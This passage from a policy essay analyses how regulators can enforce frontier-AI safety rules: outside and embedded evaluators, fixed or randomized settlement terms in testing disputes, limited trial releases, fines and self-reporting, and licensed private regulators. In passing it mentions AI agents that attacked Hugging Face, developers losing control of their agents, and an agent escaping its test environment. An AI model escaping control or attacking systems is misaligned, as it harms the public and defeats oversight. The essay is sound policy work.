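Anthropic has written some of these requirements into its policy. Its outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. They see the whole report except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, and they can publish their criticisms, including their view of whether the redactions in the public version were justified. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted report, and Anthropic promises not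 to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns.

Much of what Anthropic discloses is still its own assessment, however. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met a goal due by January 2027. The goal was to have an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards on biological and chemical weapons that performed at least as well as the outside researchers in its reward program. Anthropic set this goal, ran the comparison and graded the result.

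In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps across the industry.

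Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that began assessing Anthropic under an agreement in October, found that the company was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Anthropic's threshold for automated research also involves a doubling, so outsiders can for once compare the threshold with an outside finding, though METR and Anthropic may not measure progress in the same way. The newspaper saw METR's report as support for Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

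Anthropic's most recent act of restraint shows why access matters. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. He said that no incident had caused the delay (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*) and that Anthropic had meanwhile found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

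Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training begins. It believes that Anthropic did postpone something, mainly because the company's October prospectus, where a lie would be legally dangerous, had mentioned a delay of more than a month. But the prospectus doesn't show how long the delay would have been without the essay, or whether it cost Anthropic much. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. An embedded evaluator could at least confirm the dates.

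Anthropic is also trying out a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build more capable ones. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The difference suggests how much delay Anthropic will accept alone and how much it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. This estimate is rough because supporting a law that may never pass requires little sacrifice.

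Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists his other proposals as risk assessments both at the start of training and before release, mandatory tests and audits, embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. Authorities could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, and a company that followed the rules would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi is unimpressed by the idea that Anthropic's example will raise industry standards, because he considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate".

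Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that government authorize private bodies to certify developers that choose to take part. A certified developer would get protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, followed a similar plan. Another California bill from that year, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with the state and would create a way to report their misconduct.

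This kind of exchange could reveal some of what the regulator wants to know, because the protection is worth most to developers that fear lawsuits. But a developer might decline certification either because it is unafraid of court or because its safety practices are too weak to qualify, so the regulator would again be unable to separate the two kinds of risk tolerance. Private bodies competing for customers may also be too lenient, a danger Ball recognizes and tries to prevent by having the government oversee them.

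### What regulators reveal about themselves

Regulators also publish information that a developer can use to estimate how willing regulators are to take enforcement action. In its July 2025 guidelines for providers, the Commission said it would supervise them collaboratively and gradually. It also said that during the first year it would treat companies that had signed the code but not yet fully implemented it as acting in good faith.

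In the dispute over the forty tests, a message like this could lead a developer to think the regulator is probably cautious and to ask it to waive 31 tests instead of 22. But the Commission had no power to fine these companies during that year, so its patience was weak evidence that it was reluctant to fight. Within weeks of gaining that power, it sent formal requests for information. These take staff time and can lead to a case, so they are better evidence of resolve than its spokesman's remark about recalling models.

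California's attorney general revealed more about his willingness to enforce when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, even though he could have treated the limits of SB 53 as a reason to do nothing. Other developers now know that he will take on a difficult case against a rich opponent, at least after an incident that made international news. They know less about what he would do in a testing dispute that few voters had heard of.

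The White House's September 2026 accord with the leading developers, by contrast, is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A developer could reasonably conclude that a federal contest over safety standards is unlikely for now, but the accord does not bind state officials or the Commission.

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the serious incidents that developers disclose to it, and New York's new AI office will also issue annual reports. California's report will combine and anonymize the incidents, so developers will learn how many were disclosed but not how strictly the state enforced the rules against each company.

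## Rules and settlements that work without disclosure

Even if developers never disclose their tolerance for enforcement risk, a regulator can avoid court fights by finding terms they would accept at any level of tolerance.

### The same terms for everyone

The simplest method is to publish the terms in advance and refuse to bargain. In the dispute over the forty tests, any fixed number of waived tests from 18 to 22 is acceptable to the regulator and both types of developer, consistent with Fey and Ramsay's result that a fixed settlement can keep the peace. The regulator doesn't need to know how common each type is, only what the most tolerant developer would accept and how many waived tests the regulator itself can accept.

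If the two types are equally likely, the regulator loses the value of two and a half tests per dispute by using a fixed term of 18 instead of the low offer of 9. But with a fixed term, it doesn't have to guess the types correctly. Suppose the regulator believes that half of developers are tolerant when the true figure is 80%. The low offer then leads to a contest in four out of five disputes and gives the regulator 0.515 of the stake, compared with 0.55 from the fixed term.

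In the first of two equally important disputes, the regulator loses nothing from the fixed term, because a cautious developer that fears revealing its type won't accept fewer than 18 waived tests anyway.

Once the regulator has published the terms, it must resist making lower offers to developers that look timid. Setting the terms in statute would make this easier. The terms should also name the tests instead of waiving a fraction of them. If the rule waived half of whatever the regulator demanded, the regulator could demand twice as many tests. But a list of named tests goes out of date as models gain new abilities, and each revision gives both sides another chance to bargain.

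Some developers, such as the one with ρ = 2, will refuse any term the regulator can accept. If one developer in ten is like this, a fixed term of 18 still settles the other nine disputes, and the regulator's average share falls only from 0.55 to 0.54. Raising the term to 26 to satisfy the boldest developers would be a mistake, because every other developer would get 26 too.

### A settlement that includes a gamble

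The regulator can do better by letting the developer choose between, for example, 9 waived tests for certain and a 50% chance of 36. The tolerant developer values the gamble at 18 waived tests and takes it. The cautious developer values the gamble at exactly 9, so it is willing to take the certain 9.

Neither type of developer could expect to do better in a court contest than with the gamble. The gamble and the contest both offer the developer an even chance of 0.9 of the stake or nothing, but only the contest destroys a tenth of the stake. In a contest, the regulator would get 0.9 if it won and nothing if it lost. With the gamble, it gets the whole stake or 0.1, so it is 0.1 better off whichever way the coin falls.

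| Arrangement, if the types are equally likely | Chance of a contest | Regulator's average share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term of 18 waived tests | 0% | 0.55 |
| Final offer of 9 waived tests | 50% | 0.6125 |
| Choice between 9 waived tests and the gamble | 0% | 0.6625 |

The regulator gets as much from this menu as it would if it knew the developer's type. Conditional disclosure could also prevent every contest, but only if the developer had evidence to show, whereas the menu only requires the developer to pick an option.

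Both types are only just willing to accept these terms, so a careful regulator might improve them slightly, offering a choice between 10 waived tests for certain and a 50% chance of 37 (otherwise none). Each type then strictly prefers its own option to the other and to a contest. The regulator still averages about 0.644, more than it gets from the low offer.

The menu also works on the developer with ρ = 2, which no fixed term could satisfy. This developer is indifferent between the gamble and a contest, and the regulator gets 0.55 from the gamble instead of 0.45 from a contest.

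The regulator doesn't have to know the cautious developer's exact reservation share either. Suppose developers' reservation shares are spread evenly between 9 and 18 tests. The regulator's best certain option is then to waive 13.5 tests. Half of developers take it, the rest take the gamble, and nobody goes to court. The regulator averages about 24.3 tests, compared with 22.7 from its best single offer. Developers do slightly worse because the certain option is less generous than the single offer. With each gamble or contest valued at its certainty equivalent, the menu is worth an average of 14.6 waived tests to them, compared with 15.8 from the single offer.

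The menu works when the regulator doesn't know the developer's risk tolerance, but the regulator still needs to know how the developer rates its chances in court. A cautious developer that puts its chance of winning at 0.71 values going to court at 18 waived tests. It still values an even-odds gamble at only 9, so it refuses both options on the menu and goes to court.

The gamble can protect the public better than a partial waiver because half the time it leaves no gap in the testing. With the careless developer from the earlier example, where any gap did 0.4 of harm, the gamble leaves the regulator with 0.35, compared with 0.25 from a contest and 0.15 from waiving 18 tests. The partial waiver protects better if the first few tests find most of the dangers, since a model that gets only four tests is then much more dangerous than one that gets twenty-two. A regulator with the square-root utility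 used before, which values tests in this way, would prefer the fixed term of 18 to the menu if it thought the probability that the developer was tolerant was above 0.62.

Litigants already sign a related kind of contract, the high-low agreement, in which they go to trial but agree beforehand on the least and the most that the defendant will pay, whatever the verdict. In *Trial and Settlement* (2014), J. J. Prescott, Kathryn Spier and Albert Yoon examine an insurance company's claims and argue that these agreements suit cases where both sides are too optimistic to settle but want to avoid an extreme verdict. A high-low agreement makes a trial less risky, but the parties still have to pay for it. A regulator and a developer could save more by sending one narrow question to an arbitrator and agreeing that the developer skips 36 tests if it wins and none if it loses.

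The obvious objection is that chance would decide how much protection the public gets. Half of the tolerant developers would release a model after four tests out of forty because of a coin toss, and no official would want to explain that after a disaster. The outcome of a contest is also uncertain, but a judge has to give reasons, and the result depends at least partly on the law and the facts. In the United States, courts can strike down federal agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", and a coin toss would be hard to defend against that charge. The regulator would also have to accept the result when it lost the toss. It would be tempted to demand the missing tests under another legal power, and a developer that foresaw this wouldn't agree to the toss.

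The regulator could instead make the outcome depend on the model, by drawing four of the forty tests at random, waiving the rest if the model passed all four, and requiring the full list if it failed any. To a developer with an even chance of passing, this is the same gamble as before, and the public gets more protection from models that fail. But the developer's choice would then depend on its beliefs about its model as well as its attitude to risk. A cautious developer that was confident of passing would choose this option, while a risk-tolerant one that expected to fail would rather go to court.

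### When the developer is more optimistic about its model

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a regulator that doesn't know how dangerous each developer thinks its own AI system is. The model has two periods. In the first, the developer can release its system to everyone or test it on a limited group of users, which may reveal how harmful it is. In the second, everyone sees what the test revealed, and the developer either releases the system widely or withdraws it. Harm increases with the number of users and falls on the whole population, while the developer bears little or none of it.

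The standard remedy in economics is a Pigouvian tax, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax equal to the actual damage works perfectly if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, because the developer then weighs the same costs and benefits as society does.

The tax fails if the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose a release would bring benefits of 100, all to the developer, and might cause damage of 20,000. The regulator puts the chance of this damage at 1 in 100, so it expects damage of 200 and would forbid the release. The developer puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, so it expects to pay only 20 in tax and releases the system, even though it would have to pay for all the damage.

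The regulator could instead charge in advance for the damage it expects. A charge of 200 would stop this release, but the right charge for a trial is harder to set. An optimistic developer expects good news from a trial, so it values the trial more than society does and wants to include too many people. To correct this, the regulator would have to charge more optimistic developers more, but a developer asked how optimistic it is would pretend to be worried to pay less. Under a single rate, the most optimistic developers would run trials that are too large, and the least optimistic would run trials that are too small.

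Guerreiro and colleagues solve this by limiting quantities instead of setting prices. The regulator first decides whether the system is safe enough for immediate release. If it isn't, the regulator sets a maximum number of users for the trial, and afterwards it approves the system or orders its withdrawal. Let N be the number of potential users, κ (kappa) the number of trial users that guarantees an informative result, and (µ/κ)^α the chance that a smaller trial with µ users gives one. The best size for the trial is

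µ = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)),

up to a maximum of κ. Here Λ (capital lambda) is the expected value of what the trial could teach, per potential user, divided by the expected net harm from adding one more user to the trial, with an adjustment for how much the future matters.

Suppose there are 100 million potential users, a trial with a million users is certain to be informative, and α is 0.5. If the regulator puts Λ at 0.01, the best trial has 250,000 users and a 50% chance of being informative. A more optimistic developer that puts Λ at 0.02 would want the full million users.

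The regulator can set the limit at 250,000 without asking what the developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator and ignores most of the harm to others, so each wants a trial at least this large and will go up to the limit. In the second period, every developer also wants to release any system that the regulator would approve. The regulator doesn't have to make any promises, because it does what it thinks best once it has the results.

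This argument holds only if all developers err in the same direction. A developer more worried than the regulator might run too small a trial, and a maximum wouldn't prevent that.

The method also relies on beliefs being different from preferences. Evidence from a trial can bring the beliefs of an optimistic developer and a worried regulator closer together, but it doesn't make a bold developer less willing to gamble in court. Guerreiro and colleagues stress that the trial is meant to produce information that neither side has, not to reveal which type of developer the regulator faces.

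A regulator also has more reason to overrule a mistaken belief than an unusual preference. Guerreiro and colleagues judge social welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so a developer's optimism doesn't make a dangerous release better. But a cautious developer's dislike of gambling does make a contest worse for that developer, and a full account of a contest's downsides should include this.

A trial could still help with the forty tests. If it showed that the model was harmless, the regulator might drop most of its demands, and the developer's willingness to go to court would hardly matter. But if the results were worrying, the regulator would insist on more tests, and a risk-tolerant developer would be as ready to fight as before. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers obey the limits, so their policy covers what a regulator should require but not how to prevent a dispute over its power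 to require it.

Their model assumes that a limited trial does limited harm and that the regulator can reverse a release, so it fits some AI risks better than others. If the regulator can't reverse a release, it gains nothing by learning from the release and should approve or forbid it at the start. A developer that publishes a model's weights, for example, can't get every copy back. A trial with few users can also do great harm if one of them wants to build a weapon, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing at the time.

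Developers sometimes limit releases without an order from a regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 to learn about the risks before wider use. In their model, however, a developer left to choose the size of such a trial makes it too large.

Limited liability strengthens the case for limits over taxes. When Guerreiro and colleagues cap a developer's tax at its sales revenue, the developer ignores any damage above the cap, so taxes on actual damage no longer produce the best outcome even if everyone agrees about the risks, while maximum trial sizes and approvals still work.

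### Penalties when attitudes to risk differ

A regulator that relies on fines faces a similar difficulty, because the same threat deters some developers more than others. The economist Gary Becker's 1960s work on crime suggested that the cheapest policy is to catch few offenders and fine them heavily, since a higher fine can make up for fewer inspections. Polinsky and Shavell (1979) proved in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines* that a fine below the maximum can be better when people are risk-averse. Their later survey, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), explains that a very high fine harms risk-averse people who break the rule anyway by exposing them to a large risk. The case for lower fines and more frequent detection therefore grows stronger as people become more risk-averse.

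Frequent, moderate fines have another advantage if the regulator doesn't know how developers feel about risk. Suppose a developer with assets of 100 is considering breaking a rule. It may be cautious (its utility is the square root of its assets), risk-neutral, or risk-acceptant (its utility is the square of its assets). The table shows the most each type would pay to avoid each of two threats, both with an expected fine of 16.

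| Threat | Cautious | Risk-neutral | Risk-acceptant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 64, 25% chance of detection | 19 | 16 | 11.5 |
| Fine of 20, 80% chance of detection | 16.2 | 16 | 15.6 |

The rare, heavy fine deters a cautious developer far more than a bold one. The frequent, moderate fine deters all three developers almost equally, so the regulator hardly needs to know which one it faces. But the regulator has to spend more money and staff time, because it must detect violations more than three times as often.

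Polinsky and Shavell note an exception. If the law punishes only those who fall below a clear standard, and the penalty is enough to make everyone meet it, nobody bears any risk, and the cheapest policy is again a very high fine with few inspections. This works less well under a new AI law, because developers may be unsure what the standard requires, and the regulator or a court may mistakenly fine even careful ones. A rare fine just large enough to make a risk-neutral developer comply will also fail to deter a risk-acceptant one.

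A regulator can't count on the caution of individual executives either. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a company and its employee can usually decide by contract which of them will bear a fine. If an executive is more afraid of fines than the company is, the company can agree to pay the executive's fines. Deterrence then depends on the risk tolerance of whoever is most willing to take on the risk.

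### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

A developer often learns that it has broken a rule before the regulator does. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) proposes that a violator who confesses should pay a penalty equal to, or slightly less than, the certainty equivalent of the risk it would otherwise face. This gives the violator a reason to confess and keeps breaking the rule almost as unattractive as before. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a violator has a 10% chance of being detected and fined $1,000. If the fine for confessing is $99, just below the expected fine of $100, risk-neutral violators will confess.

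This saves the regulator the cost of investigating violators who confess, and it spares those violators the risk of a larger fine. Polinsky and Shavell add that early reports can help someone contain the damage, as with a toxic leak. An early report could also help someone contain the damage from an AI agent that had escaped from its test environment.

The proposal is harder to apply when violators' attitudes to risk differ and the regulator can't see them. With the rare fine of 64, a penalty of 19 for confessing would attract only cautious developers. A penalty of 16 would also attract risk-neutral ones, but a risk-acceptant developer would confess only if the penalty was 11.5 or less. At 11.5 every violator would confess, but breaking the rule would then cost a cautious developer much less than the 19 it considered equivalent to the threat of the fine.

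Combining self-reporting with frequent, moderate fines largely avoids this problem. A penalty of 15.5 for confessing is then low enough that all three developers would confess, and it only slightly weakens the deterrent for the cautious one. The regulator has to be able to detect 80% of unreported violations, but it can concentrate on developers that report nothing.

A developer might also confess to a minor incident to hide a serious one. Kaplow and Shavell show that the regulator should therefore investigate developers more often the less they admit to. If s is the maximum total penalty, r_max is the highest penalty for an honest report and r is the penalty for what the developer has reported, the chance of an investigation should be

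(r_max − r)/(s − r).

Suppose s is 100 and r_max is 20. The regulator investigates 20% of developers that report nothing, about 11% of those that report an incident with a penalty of 10, and none of those that report the worst kind of incident. A risk-neutral developer that hides the worst kind by reporting the lesser one expects to pay 10 plus an 11% chance of another 90, or about 20 in total, the same as the penalty for reporting honestly. A more risk-tolerant developer would still prefer to lie, so a regulator that doesn't know developers' attitudes to risk has to investigate more often than these rates.

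Self-reporting has a greater advantage over enforcement by investigation alone when investigations are unreliable. Kaplow and Shavell explain that if investigators sometimes clear a guilty party or blame an innocent one, the regulator needs more investigations to get the same deterrent effect, so it saves more when a report makes an investigation unnecessary. This matters for AI because investigators may struggle to work out afterwards what a model did and why.

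Developers will report themselves only if they trust the regulator to keep its side of the bargain. After OpenAI told California how often it had lost control of its agents, the state used the figure in its lawsuit. California hadn't promised leniency, but other developers may still conclude that reporting is risky. They also have less reason to trust one regulator's promise if another can use the same report under a different law. To make a promise of reduced penalties credible, a legislature may have to limit how other enforcers can use the report, which means giving up some cases they could have won.

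### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a larger change. A government would set the safety outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one but could choose which, whereas the certification Ball proposes would be optional.

The developer's choice of private regulator could work like the menu of settlements. One private regulator might require all forty tests before release. Another might require only twenty but monitor the model closely afterwards, with the power to suspend it if something went wrong. A cautious developer might pay more for the predictable option, while a bolder one might accept the chance of a suspension in return for an earlier release. The government wouldn't have to know which developers were cautious, but it would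 have to measure whether each private regulator was achieving the required level of safety. Safety against catastrophes is difficult to measure, because a private regulator can be careless for years before anything goes wrong.

The main danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. A private regulator's income comes from the developers it regulates, and there are so few frontier developers that losing one could greatly reduce that income. Credit-rating agencies were in a similar position before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many top-rated securities later lost most of their value.

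The government's main defense against a lenient private regulator is the threat to withdraw its license. Suppose a regulator has two customers, each worth 50 in future profits, and could win a third by being lenient. If the government catches it being lenient, it loses its license and all of those profits. A risk-neutral regulator would be lenient unless the chance of losing its license was at least one in three, since it values a two-thirds chance of 150 the same as a certain 100. A risk-acceptant regulator whose utility is the square of its profits would be lenient unless that chance was at least 56%.

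So the government would again need to know a company's risk tolerance, this time the private regulator's. The government could reduce the temptation by assigning private regulators to developers at random and paying them from a common fund. But developers would then lose their choice of regulator, which had allowed the government to manage without knowing the developers' risk tolerance.
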